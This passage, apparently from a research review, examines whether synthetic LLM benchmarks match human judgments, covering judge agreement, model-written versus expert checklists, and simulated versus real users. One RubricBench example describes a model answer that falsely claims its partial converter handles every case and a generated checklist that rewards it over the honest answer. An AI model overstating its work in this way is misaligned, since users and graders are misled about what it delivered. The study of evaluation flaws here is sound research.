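After the first 100 items, adding 400 more raised accuracy by only about 2.5 points, while adding more variety to the details of the prompts raised it by over 6. This fits the theory that a longer test reduces only noise, although some of the remaining mismatch may come from noise in the Arena's own ranking. The choice of models mattered more. On the same Claude-written English items, accuracy was 85.3% with Claude as the judge and 70.1% with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. When Claude judged items written by other models, accuracy was between 75% and 81%.

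Majurski and Matuszek (2025), in *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, also report a close match. Models wrote questions about passages that already had human-written questions. The rankings from the two sets of questions had a Spearman correlation of 0.91, and the accuracy scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.74. But in all but one of the datasets, a model had first reworded the human questions to make sense without the passage and added wrong answer options where needed. Both tests therefore contained model-written text, which may have made their results more similar.

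### Three models and three experts

*FinResearchBench II* (Luan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that models can apply a checklist as experts do. It uses 104 questions that users had put to a financial research service, with reports on each from ten commercial research agents. Models read the reports and wrote 14,450 yes/no criteria. Three financial analysts and three models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro) gave verdicts on a sample of 4,052 items, each a criterion applied to one report.

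The majority verdicts of the two panels agreed on 90.42% of the items, with a kappa of 0.81. The agreement rate is almost the same as the 90.91% for FB-Bench's judge, but it is easier to interpret. The kappa implies that chance agreement was about 50%, so the verdicts were not lopsided. There is also a human baseline, as two analysts agreed with each other 81.1% of the time on average, and a model and an analyst 84.8%. The panels were unanimous or split as follows:

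| | Experts unanimous | Experts split |
|---|---|---|
| Models unanimous | 2,867 | 569 |
| Models split | 245 | 371 |

When both panels were unanimous, they gave the same verdict on 98.67% of items. On items where at least one panel was split, their majority verdicts matched only about 70% of the time.

Luan and colleagues then used the models alone to filter the criteria. The first filter kept a criterion only if the three models agreed on all ten reports for its question, which left 3,687 criteria. The second removed criteria that every report met or every report failed, which left 2,600, or 18% of the original pool.

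The first filter discards a criterion if the models disagree about it on even one of ten reports, and only 25.5% of criteria passed. The models were unanimous on 84.8% of the sampled items, so about 19% (0.848¹⁰) would have passed if disagreements occurred independently. Many of the discarded criteria were probably removed unnecessarily, because the experts were unanimous on 245 of the 616 items that split the models.

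The filter may also change what the benchmark measures. When the same judge graded the same reports three times, its verdicts changed most often on criteria about insight (10.0%) and least often on criteria about following instructions (6.9%). Requiring unanimity therefore probably removes a larger share of the insight criteria, which matter a great deal in a financial report. The criteria also come from the ten agents' own reports, so they are unlikely to cover anything that all ten overlooked.

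Luan and colleagues accept losing good criteria because they prefer a smaller, more reliable set. They call the remaining criteria "gold", by which they mean reproducible and informative, not proven correct. The final ranking changed little when they left out any one judge, with a rank correlation of 0.988. However, the analysts never ranked the reports, so it is unknown whether they would also have put Kimi first and Perplexity last.

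### More agreement between judges, but not with people

If agreement among models indicates a good criterion, rewriting the criteria they disagree on should improve a checklist. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested this with five judges: three Claude models, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. They split the grading criteria for three datasets into 75 clauses and identified those the judges disagreed on most. Claude Opus 5.5 rewrote these clauses without seeing any human ratings. As a control, it followed the same instructions to rewrite an equal number of clauses chosen at random from the rest.

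The judges then graded new items from HealthBench, SummEval (news summaries) and USR (chat replies), all of which have human ratings. Compared with the original criteria, rewriting the contested clauses had these effects, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| Dataset | Change in agreement between judges | Change in agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| SummEval | +0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021) |
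| HealthBench | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003) |
| USR | +0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) | +0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023) |

The middle column uses Krippendorff's alpha, and the last uses a different measure for each dataset. After correction for multiple tests, the only significant change in the table is the increase in agreement between judges on SummEval. That increase came from rewriting the contested clauses in particular, because rewriting random ones left alpha almost unchanged.

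Han and Kim explain that disagreement between judges shows which clauses are ambiguous but not how the human raters read them. Suppose a checklist item is whether a notice to tenants is "short", and the judges disagree about a 70-word notice. If an editor changed the item to "60 words or shorter", all the judges would fail the notice. If the human raters considered 70 words short, the judges would now agree on the wrong verdict.

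The experiment has limits. Only 15% of the HealthBench items involved a rewritten criterion, and the editor came from the same model family as three of the judges. The SummEval interval also includes a small improvement in agreement with people. Dropping contested criteria, as Luan and colleagues did, may work better than rewriting them. Han and Kim cite a 2026 method, CalibratedRubric, that drops such criteria and raised agreement with human labels. Still, Han and Kim's results undermine the assumption that judges who agree more with one another must also agree more with people.

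Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, measured how far the two kinds of agreement can diverge. Five judges and three people rated 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages. The average correlations between two raters were:

| Quality rated | Two judges | Two people | A judge and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting the task's checkable requirements | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
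| Linguistic acceptability | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Hallucinations | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.24 |

On the last two qualities, the judges agreed with one another as much as people agreed with one another, but they agreed much less with people. Averaging more judges only brought the result closer to the judges' shared view. The gap between judges and people was smaller for checkable requirements, which may help explain why the yes/no criteria in FinResearchBench II worked so well.

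The choice of comparison can hide the gap between LLM judges and people. When Mukherjee and colleagues compared judges with the average of three people's scores instead of one person's, the correlation on checkable requirements rose from 0.42 to 0.52. That is higher than the 0.47 correlation between two people, although the judges had not improved.

### Why a high rank correlation can mislead

Models of very different strength are easy to put in order. Suppose two tests measure the same quality, each with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 3 points. If the models' true scores have a standard deviation of s, the expected correlation between the tests is

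s² / (s² + 3²)

The correlation is 0.96 for a mix of weak and strong models with s = 15, but 0.31 for a group of leading models with s = 2, although the tests are the same. Perlitz and colleagues found this pattern across dozens of real benchmarks, which agreed less on models with neighbouring ranks than on a random selection and almost never agreed on the top three. A buyer choosing between the two or three best models can therefore learn little from a high correlation across twenty models.

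Small samples of models add uncertainty. For an observed Pearson correlation of 0.9, the usual formula, which assumes normally distributed scores, gives these 95% intervals:

| Number of models | Interval |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.09 to 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.62 to 0.98 |
| 20 | 0.76 to 0.96 |

In the data of Perlitz and colleagues, tau between Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99, depending on which models they included. Agreement also depended on the reference benchmark. The second version of the Alpaca benchmark had a tau of 0.82 with the Arena but only 0.57 with MT-Bench, although all three supposedly measure similar abilities. Perlitz and colleagues recommend using at least ten randomly chosen models, averaging several reference benchmarks and reporting agreement separately for groups of neighbouring models. They also recommend judging a benchmark's correlation against those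 of similar benchmarks, not against a fixed threshold. Together, their recommendations on references, models and metrics cut the standard deviation of the results from 0.31 to 0.10.

Even a perfect copy of a benchmark would not reach a correlation of 1 with the original, because every test contains noise. In *Judging by the Cover* (2026), removing questions with superficial clues from TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, produced a ranking of 14 models that correlated at 0.915 with the original ranking. Random subsets of the same size averaged 0.961, so the smaller number of questions could account for nearly half of the shortfall from 1. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) excluded eight of 56 benchmarks because their rankings were unreliable, then compared the rest.

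Testing more models on more items does not correct a bias that both benchmarks share. For example, Arena voters and a judge model might both prefer long, confident answers. Suppose that, across models, true quality has a standard deviation of 3 points, the shared bias has a standard deviation of 4, and each benchmark's own error has a standard deviation of 2, all independent. The correlation between the benchmarks is (3² + 4²)/(3² + 4² + 2²) = 0.86, but the correlation of either one with true quality is only 3/√29 = 0.56. Averaging several reference benchmarks would not remove the bias if they all had it.

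### Rankings carry over better than scores

A synthetic test can keep the order of the systems and still give the wrong impression of how good they are. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RealMath-Eval*, had four judges grade 224 solutions by high-school students and 224 that models had written in the role of a student, for the same mathematics problems. Experts graded both sets. The table gives the share of solutions on which the judge was at least two points off:

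| Judge | Model-written solutions | Students' solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.8% | 28.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 17.4% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 26.9% | 41.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 43.4% | 48.7% |

The rank correlation is 0.8, since only the top two judges change places. But Gemini makes serious errors more than twice as often on real students' solutions as on synthetic ones. Two people graded 50 of the students' solutions and never differed by two points or more, so unclear grading rules do not explain the errors.

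Other fields show similar results. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026), judges' results on human and synthetic proof-grading items correlated at 0.89, but their agreement with the correct grades was 0.07 lower on the human items, on a scale similar to kappa. Bommarito (2026) found that rankings on *SHELF*, a synthetic benchmark for library cataloguing, carried over to real texts and catalogue records more reliably than scores did. He therefore recommends using *SHELF* to compare models, but not to predict their accuracy in a real catalogue.

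A close match between synthetic and human results can justify using a cheap synthetic test to sort systems similar to those compared, on similar tasks and with the same judge. It does not show that the scores are right, that the order of two close competitors is reliable, or that the match will hold for new models with different weaknesses. The evidence for feedback benchmarks is even more indirect, because all of these studies concern other tasks. None of them compared the same models' rankings on human-written and model-written complaints.

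## Experiments that replace human checklists with model-written ones

Comparing a whole synthetic benchmark with a human one does not show which part of the pipeline causes a difference. Other researchers therefore change one part and keep the rest the same. Several of these experiments concern the checklist, which can fail in two ways. The generator can write the wrong questions, for example by leaving out a question about whether a notice to tenants gives the right address. The judge can also misapply a good question, for example by accepting a 70-word notice as "60 words or shorter". A better judge would fix only the second problem.

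### The gap in RubricBench

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,147 pairs of answers from existing datasets, with the preferred answer in each pair labeled. For each request, two expert annotators independently wrote checklists without seeing the answers. A senior reviewer then merged the two lists and kept only the questions both annotators agreed on. Most final lists had four to six yes/no questions.

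Judge models then chose the better answer in each pair with no checklist, with a checklist they had written themselves from the request, and with the human checklist. The two checklist conditions used the same judge and the same grading instructions, so only the source of the checklist differed. The table gives the percentage of correct choices:

| Judge | No checklist | Own checklist | Own minus none | Human checklist | Human minus own |
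|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 19.0 | 84.9 | 27.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 6.5 | 73.4 | 26.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 3.1 | 82.9 | 28.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0 | 56.4 | 4.4 | 84.7 | 28.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4 | 58.0 | 1.6 | 85.3 | 27.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 2.4 | 84.2 | 24.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 3.1 | 82.5 | 22.1 |

Every judge did better with its own checklist than with none. DeepSeek gained 19 points, and the other six judges gained 1.6 to 6.5. Some of this gain may come from the procedure, because the checklist instructions require the judge to assess both answers point by point, while the instructions without a checklist require a general comparison.

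More computation did not close the gap between model-written and human checklists. With 32 sampled checklists instead of four, GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8%, and Gemini 3 Flash's stayed at about 57%. Extra rounds of refinement changed either model's accuracy by at most one percentage point. But Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% with just two questions drawn at random from the human checklist.

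The size of the gap depends on the type of request. These are DeepSeek's results:

| Type of request | Share of pairs | Own checklist | Human checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 8.8% | 62.9 | 71.0 |
| General chat | 36.5% | 61.3 | 79.7 |
| Science and mathematics | 23.8% | 55.6 | 89.2 |
| Coding | 23.9% | 58.7 | 92.6 |
| Safety | 7.0% | 31.3 | 95.0 |

The gap is smallest for instruction following, probably because those requests state most of their requirements. A complaint such as "you left out the times" also states what the user wants, so the gap may be smaller for feedback benchmarks too. However, RubricBench has no separate results for replies to complaints.

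In the safety pairs, the human checklist can require a refusal, while the model's checklist may include an item on whether the answer supplies everything the user requested. This difference is partly a matter of policy, and a builder could tell the generator which requests call for a refusal. But safety accounts for only about 4.5 points of DeepSeek's 27-point gap, so a clearer policy would leave most of it.

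### How a checklist can reward the wrong answer

In one RubricBench example, a user asks for Java code that converts SQL queries to MongoDB queries and handles "all the cases". The annotators considered a complete converter unrealistic, so their checklist covers whether the answer acknowledges this, states which queries it supports, and provides code for those.

The model's checklist requires the answer to cover "all the cases" and to use a particular software library and programming pattern, neither of which the user mentioned. One answer offers a partial converter but claims it handles everything. The other explains that handling every case is not feasible and proposes a converter for a limited set of queries. The human checklist favours the second answer, but the model's checklist favours the first because the honest answer fails the completeness question.

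Another user asks what the savings will be on 120,000 over 30 years but gives no interest rate. The human checklist rewards an answer that asks for the rate. The model's checklist tests the arithmetic, so it rewards an answer that assumes 3% and penalises the one that asks.

Errors like these could change a ranking because they would bias scores differently for different candidates. A candidate that often points out impossible requests or asks for missing information would lose points on many items, while a more compliant candidate would gain them.

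### How the selection of pairs affects the result

Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose difficult pairs. They kept a pair if it met at least one of three conditions:

- The request has several requirements, some of them unstated.
- The worse answer looks better, because it is at least 1.5 times as long, better formatted or more confident.
- Judge models made at least two reasoning errors when they evaluated the pair.

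The last two conditions select pairs that tend to fool judges, which helps explain why, without a checklist, two models did worse than guessing. Judges would probably score higher on ordinary pairs.

The selection probably also widens the gap between the two kinds of checklist. Suppose a model adds an unnecessary question about formatting. The question does no harm when the better answer is also better formatted, as it may be in an ordinary pair. In RubricBench the worse answer is often better formatted, so the question can reverse the verdict.

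The human checklists also had more quality control. The annotators tried some of them on other model answers to make sure the checklists separated good answers from bad ones. The experiment therefore compares checklists from an expert team with checklists from a model that saw only the request. It does not test the common compromise, used for FB-Bench and RefineBench, in which people revise a model's draft.

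### What counts as a hallucinated question

Zhang and colleagues also compared the model-written questions with the human ones. Five methods of writing checklists recovered between 26% (TICK) and 54% (CheckEval) of the human questions. CheckEval may have done best because people supply its starting criteria. Between 54% and 76% of the model-written questions matched no human question, a share that Zhang and colleagues call the "hallucination rate".

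The name is misleading, because a sensible question counts as hallucinated if the annotators did not include it. The matching rule is also strict, since a model-written question matches a human one only if essentially the same answers would pass both. Suppose the human checklist for the tenants' notice has one question about whether it gives both the start and end times, and a model writes a separate question for each time. Neither of the model's questions matches the human one, so both could count as hallucinations.

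A separate analysis suggests that far fewer questions are irrelevant. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated how necessary each question was for the request and gave the lowest rating to 17.9% of the model-written questions and 10.1% of the human ones. Zhang and colleagues also don't report how often two people's questions match, although their annotators wrote independent lists that could have been compared. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* reports a manual comparison for InFoBench in which more than half of 274 human and model-written questions had an equivalent in the other list.

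A better comparison for benchmark builders is between the results that checklists produce. For GenRubric, Chen and colleagues took 700 requests with expert checklists and measured whether the generated checklists ranked the same answers in the same order as the expert ones did. Two checklists with quite different questions can do equally well on this measure. The 22- to 28-point gap in RubricBench doesn't depend on matching questions either, so the problems with the hallucination rate don't affect it.

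### People with a model's checklist

To separate writing from applying, Zhang and colleagues had two people judge 100 of the pairs with both kinds of checklist and compared them with Gemini:

| Who judged the answers | Human checklist | Gemini's checklist |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92% | 61% |
| Gemini | 83% | 54% |

Human judges did 31 points worse with Gemini's checklist than with the human-written one, and Gemini did 29 points worse. Gemini did only 9 points worse than human judges when both used the human checklist, and 7 points worse when both used Gemini's. On these pairs, poorly written criteria lowered performance three to four times as much as poor application of the criteria. The sample is small, and the 7- and 9-point differences could partly be chance, but the differences of about 30 points could not.

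The experiment lacks a condition in which people judge without a checklist, so it can't show whether Gemini's checklists lowered their scores (if they would have scored 85% on their own) or just failed to help (if they would have scored 60%).

*Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) provides further evidence that changing the judge does not repair a bad checklist. It compares three Claude models of different sizes as judges. When two of them regraded reports that the third had graded, their answers to individual questions agreed at least 97% of the time. After four rounds of automatic rewriting without safeguards, one checklist's score on a quality measure fell from at least 97% to 5.6% under all three judges. The judges may share some errors, though, because they come from the same model family.

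These results also limit what the agreement studies can show. In FinResearchBench II, for example, the analysts and the models gave the same verdict on 90% of items, but both were applying criteria that models had written. The study therefore tested only how the criteria were applied, and in RubricBench that step caused the smaller loss.

### When a model's checklist is worse than none

RubricBench found modest gains from model-written checklists, but Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, found that simple ones did harm. They tested two judges on the 350 pairs of JudgeBench and on PPE, a set of about 10,200 pairs with votes from Chatbot Arena users. Each judge wrote its own checklists:

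| Checklist | JudgeBench, GPT-4o | JudgeBench, Llama-3.1-405B | PPE, GPT-4o | PPE, Llama-3.1-405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 57.4 | 67.1 | 66.9 |
| Written from the request alone | 42.9 | 41.5 | 55.2 | 56.7 |
| Written with sample answers | 66.8 | 56.0 | 64.7 | 65.9 |
| Refined by their method | 73.3 | 64.8 | 73.7 | 70.9 |

Checklists written from the request alone lowered accuracy by 10 to 16 points in all four tests. Where accuracy fell below 50%, the cause may have been ties rather than questions that favoured wrong answers. Under the scoring rule that Shen and colleagues describe, a judge prefers an answer only if its total is strictly higher. Generic questions that both answers satisfy would produce ties, which may have counted as errors. RubricBench's judges avoided this problem because they had to name a winner after going through the checklist, which may be one reason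 simple checklists helped there.

The refined method starts with a checklist that the model writes after seeing eight sample answers. If more than two of these answers satisfy a question, the model splits it into more specific ones. The method drops questions that repeat others, and also questions that favour answers by Llama 3 8B, a small model, over answers by GPT-4o. Finally, it reduces the weight of questions that tend to give the same results, so that three versions of the same question do not count three times. The average checklist grows from about 7 questions to 20.

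The source of the sample answers made a large difference. On JudgeBench, GPT-4o scored 72.4% when all the samples came from Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 62.3% when it had written them itself. Shen and colleagues attribute this to exposure to different styles of reasoning. However, JudgeBench problems have correct answers, and Gemini could probably solve some that GPT-4o could not, so its samples may have given GPT-4o the correct answers. GPT-4o's smaller gain on PPE, 6.6 points over using no checklist, fits this explanation because everyday chat requests often have no single correct answer.

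*Are Checklists Really Useful* is more favourable to simple checklists, at least for comparing two answers. Its pairs come from LLMBar, where human annotators agree more than 90% of the time. Six of the eight judges did worse with no checklist than with any of six kinds of model-written checklist. The results were less clear when judges rated single answers from 1 to 5, and the basic checklist gave the worst agreement with people for half of the judges. Using checklists only where a judge's repeated verdicts were inconsistent made a statistically significant difference in 20 of 48 judge-checklist combinations for pairs, and in none for single ratings.

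### Showing the generator expert examples

Builders who already have some expert checklists can show them to a model as examples. In *RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026), a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote checklists for 300 HealthBench conversations. It received instructions alone, instructions plus 20 random examples of physicians' checklists, or instructions plus 20 examples from the most similar conversations. A smaller Qwen model then graded one physician-written answer per conversation, once with the generated checklist and once with the physicians' own.

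When the generator reasoned before writing, the rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.43 with instructions only, 0.47 with random examples and 0.50 with similar ones. Similar examples without reasoning gave 0.55, so the choice of examples accounts for only part of the gain to that figure. Similar examples also reduced the share of physicians' criteria with no close match from 56% to 41%, but the checklists were more repetitive.

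Some of the improvement may arise simply because the model misuses negative points when given only instructions. In one of Dhole and Agichtein's examples, a woman is in labour at a rural health post that has no surgery unit. With instructions only, the model wrote ten criteria, five of them with negative points. In HealthBench's format, criteria with negative points should describe harmful behaviour, but all five describe good behaviour. For instance, an answer loses 5 points if it "avoids suggesting any home management of complications without professional care".

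The positive criteria add up to 17 points and the negative ones to −17, but the negative criteria deduct points for avoiding dangerous advice instead of for giving it. An answer that did everything right would therefore score (17 − 17)/17 = 0, and one that met the positive criteria but also gave all the dangerous advice would score 1. With examples from similar conversations, only one of the five negative criteria had this mistake.

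The average scores suggest that the problem was common. The physician-written answers averaged 0.37 when graded with the physicians' checklists and −0.04 when graded with the checklists written from instructions only. Adding even random examples raised the average to 0.40. The generator evidently learned from the examples how the points work as well as what matters medically. A builder could catch reversed signs with a simple check.

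The correlations are also little evidence of whether two checklists would rank the same candidate first. Each conversation has only one answer, so the correlations show only whether the checklists are strict on the same conversations.

### Detailed criteria and expert guidance

Good criteria may not be enough if the judge lacks the knowledge to apply them. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *DEER*, a benchmark of long research reports, had five models grade 45 reports that experts had also rated. They added help for the judges in stages:

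| What the judges used | Correlation with experts | Agreement between judges (alpha) |
|---|---|---|
| Overall impression | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| Broad qualities | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| 101 detailed criteria | 0.64 | 0.33 |
| Detailed criteria and expert guidance | 0.73 | 0.55 |

The correlation fell by 0.02 when the judges received the detailed criteria. That drop means little, because the correlations of individual judges had a standard deviation of about 0.12. But the 101 criteria evidently brought no clear benefit on their own, while the guidance did.

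Experts wrote the 101 criteria in *DEER*, so it is not evidence that models write worse criteria. The criteria are the same for every report, so they can't specify what a particular report should contain. A judge must know the physics to decide whether an analysis of a physics problem is complete. The guidance gives the judge this knowledge by listing the points that an adequate report on the topic should cover. Experts derived these points from exam questions with known answers and rationales.

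The guidance is in effect a second checklist, written for each task. Its success could count as better application of the general criteria, because the judges understood them better, or as better checklist writing, because the criteria became more specific. Either way, the checklist should include anything the judge is unlikely to know. The checklist writer then has to know it, which is difficult for a model that sees only the request.

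### Different models write different criteria

It would matter little which model wrote the checklist if models agreed on what makes an answer good. Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi (2026) tested this in *Learning to Judge* with GER-Eval, a method in which models design their own criteria for judging text and then apply them. The models produced understandable criteria that suited the task, and each could apply its own, but scoring became less reliable on factual and knowledge-intensive tasks.

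The criteria transferred less well from one model to another. Siro and colleagues describe evaluation as "consistent within models but fragmented across them", although GPT-4o's criteria transferred better than those of open models such as Llama. A builder who tests a checklist only with the model that wrote it could therefore overestimate its reliability. Replacing that model could also change what the benchmark rewards, even if the tasks and candidates stay the same.

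### Errors in applying good criteria

Even with human checklists, the best judge in RubricBench chose correctly only 85.3% of the time. Zhang and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to disagreement about what makes a good answer and to mistakes in applying the checklist. In one of their examples, a user needs a complete replacement for a piece of code. The judge notes that one answer fails this requirement, then prefers it anyway because it explains the problem better.

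Some of their other examples look more like gaps in the checklist. In one, both answers satisfy every question, so the judge breaks the tie with its own criterion. Zhang and colleagues classify this as an error of application, but the checklist gave the judge no basis for choosing. In another, the judge counts how many questions each answer satisfies, although the annotators considered some questions more important than others. The checklist needed explicit weights to show this.

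Tests of single criteria measure more directly how well judges apply them. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tests whether judges can tell if research answers and coding agents' work meet individual criteria. It reports balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on criteria that are met and on those that aren't, so guessing gives 50%. GPT-5.4 scored 91.4% and 89.4% in the two domains. The open model GPT-OSS-120B scored 88.9% and 77.1%. Llama-3.1-8B scored 61.7% in the second domain, which was the harder one for both open models.

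If its errors were independent, a judge that is right on 91% of questions would get all five questions on a checklist right only 62% of the time. *RubricEval* (2026), a similar test for instruction following, found that even GPT-4o and Claude 4.5 struggled with its hard cases. Judges did better when they considered one criterion at a time instead of the whole checklist, and when they reasoned explicitly before answering.

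A weak judge can also make a good question look bad. *Are Checklists Really Useful* tested checklists that had moved a judge's scores away from people's by removing questions one at a time. About 40% of the questions were harmful, meaning the scores moved closer to people's without them. The researchers read 204 of the most harmful questions, found 87% of them reasonable, and concluded that the human ratings may have been inconsistent. But the judge model had only 7 billion parameters and may have answered reasonable questions wrongly.

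The wording of a criterion also affects how reliably a judge applies it. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026), GPT-5 graded proposed software fixes five times on each of 200 criteria, 100 written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 100 by Qwen3-32B, a smaller model. GPT-5's verdict changed at least once on 2% of Claude's criteria and 9% of Qwen's.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a study of criteria from HealthBench and a set of research tasks, predicts judges' verdicts better than chance from the text of the criterion alone. The paper links this to ambiguous wording, but some predictability is normal. For example, most notices about a water outage mention water, so anyone could guess the verdict on whether a notice does.

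## Comparisons of simulated users with real people

Besides a checklist, a feedback benchmark needs a user who reacts to the answer, and a model usually plays that part too. Researchers have tested these simulators in two ways. Some replace the simulator with real people and keep the tasks and the assistant the same. Others have a simulator write the next user message in a logged conversation and compare it with what the real user wrote.

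### People in the simulator's place

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, took the first approach with tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents. In each task, a user wants something from an airline or a shop, such as a changed booking, and the agent has to arrange it within the company's rules. Normally a model plays the user, following written instructions, and a program checks whether the company's database ends up in the expected state. Zhou and colleagues gave the instructions for 165 tasks to 451 paid participants, with three conversations per task, and had 31 models play the same users. The agent was always GPT-5.2.

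Their User-Sim Index runs from 0 to 100 and is the average of six scores. Four describe behaviour: the style of the messages, how much information the user gives and how early, how the user expresses doubt or asks for clarification, and how the user reacts when things go wrong. Each of these averages several simple measurements. If a measurement is M for the simulator and H for people, its score is

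100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H)

For example, GPT-4o used a polite phrase in 49.0% of its turns and people in 15.3%, which gives 100 × 2 × 15.3/64.3 = 48. The fifth score compares the agent's success rates with simulators and with people on tasks of similar difficulty. The sixth compares the ratings that simulators and people gave the agent. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the best simulator, the index is

(45.1 + 86.6 + 74.5 + 87.6 + 74.3 + 88.1) / 6 = 76.0

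The three groups of participants scored 92.7 when compared with one another. More capable models were often worse simulators. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, while the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7.

Small differences in the index mean little, because the formula is very sensitive to how often rare behaviours occur. On one subset of tasks, people asked a clarifying question in 0.8% of turns. A simulator that never asks one scores 0 on this measure, and one that asks in 1.0% of turns scores 89. The index also compares averages, so a simulator that got angry at the wrong moments could still match people's overall rate of anger.

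The individual measurements are more informative. These are some of the largest differences for GPT-4o:

| Share of the user's turns | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite phrase | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expression of uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Change of approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

When an agent asked for a name and postcode, one participant typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273". In the same role, GPT-4o wrote full sentences and explained that it didn't remember the order number. The simulated conversation took three turns, while the real one took eight. In another task, the agent opened the wrong booking. The participant answered "Wrong reservation" and repeated it, while GPT-4o apologised and suggested something else the agent could do.

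Patient, well-organised users make the agent's job easier. GPT-5.2 succeeded on 63.6% of tasks with people and on up to 77.8% with simulators, and most of the general-purpose simulators gave it a higher success rate than people did. Part of this gap may instead come from participants who misread the instruction and asked for the wrong change, which the program would count as the agent's failure. The program's verdicts are also doubtful. Later audits found faults in some of the tasks, and participants considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the program marked as failed.

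Simulators also rated the agent more generously than people did. GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations as the participants, and its scores for how human the agent seemed were 1.11 points higher on a three-point scale. Its overall ratings were higher by 18% of the scale, but it was slightly stricter about whether the agent had completed the task.

Zhou and colleagues tried to fix the behaviour with a prompt that told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back and show frustration. On 50 tasks, its rate of polite turns fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. But its rate of expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people, and the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

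### Profiles taken from real conversations

In *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) got much better results from simulators. They collected 909 conversations between 107 crowd workers and nine assistants, about half on mathematics problems and half on writing a document such as an email or a story. The workers chose their own problem or topic and rated the assistant from 1 to 10. GPT-4o then played the user in new conversations with the same assistants, and a second copy of GPT-4o gave the ratings.

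The basic simulator was given only the task and some background, while the improved version also received a profile of one worker, which GPT-4o had extracted from that worker's real conversation. A profile could include which concepts a student understood, how long their messages were and how they asked for help. In tutoring, the simulator's average message fell from 90 words in the basic version to 24 in the improved one, compared with 16 for people.

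Profiles raised the rank correlation between simulated and human ratings from 0.61 to 0.77 in tutoring and from 0.55 to 0.70 in writing. A simulated conversation cost about $0.10 and one with a person cost $5 to $7, so Dou and colleagues estimate that simulation costs under 3% as much as human evaluation. That figure excludes the roughly $10,000 they spent on the real conversations the profiles were based on.

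The correlations are imprecise because each is based on only 27 groups, one for every combination of assistant and difficulty level or document type. If the groups were independent, the standard 95% confidence intervals would be 0.55 to 0.89 for tutoring and 0.44 to 0.85 for writing. Dou and colleagues also used the same conversations to choose the best of several kinds of profile, which probably makes the correlations slightly too high. In writing, people rated all the assistants about equally except the two weak Phi-3 models, so those two may account for much of the correlation.

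Some of the remaining error comes from the judge. When GPT-4o rated the real conversations, its ratings correlated with the workers' at 0.83 in tutoring and 0.89 in writing. Even a perfect simulator would therefore not have reached a correlation of 1 with this judge.

### Why both results can hold

Zhou and colleagues tested whether one agent gets the same score from simulators as from people, while Dou and colleagues tested whether several assistants rank in the same order with simulators as with people. Both results could be true if a simulator's patience mostly raises every assistant's score by a similar amount, which would leave the order intact. Participants in the tau-bench study talked only to GPT-5.2, so the study can't show whether simulators also change the ranking of agents.

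Dou and colleagues' simulators also had better information, because each profile described one person doing the same task, whereas the failed prompt on tau-bench described users in general. Making such profiles requires real conversations, and a builder who has them could use the real complaints directly.

Averaging also helps, because each of the 27 groups contains about 17 real conversations, so mistakes about individual users partly cancel out. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people from 52 countries talked to the same four models, and GPT-4o then played a simulated twin of each person. The twins recovered the broad ranking of the models, but they predicted individual judgments far less accurately than people reproduced their own. The twins also resembled one another more than the participants did, chose different topics and were more influenced by an answer's position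 on the screen. Such a simulator may be good enough to tell a weak model from a strong one, but not to establish whether a particular user would complain.

### When real users complain

Complaints are the most important part of user behaviour for a feedback benchmark. The main source of real ones is WildChat, a public collection of conversations from people who received free access to ChatGPT models in exchange for sharing their logs. Estimates of how often these users gave feedback depend on what counts as feedback. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 3.1 Pro to label 238,636 user turns and found criticism in 14% and praise in 1%. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) annotated 34 conversations by hand and found feedback in the second turn of 30. It also counted rephrased requests and requests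 for missing information, many of which Naous and colleagues would call neutral. Both papers found that praise was rare.

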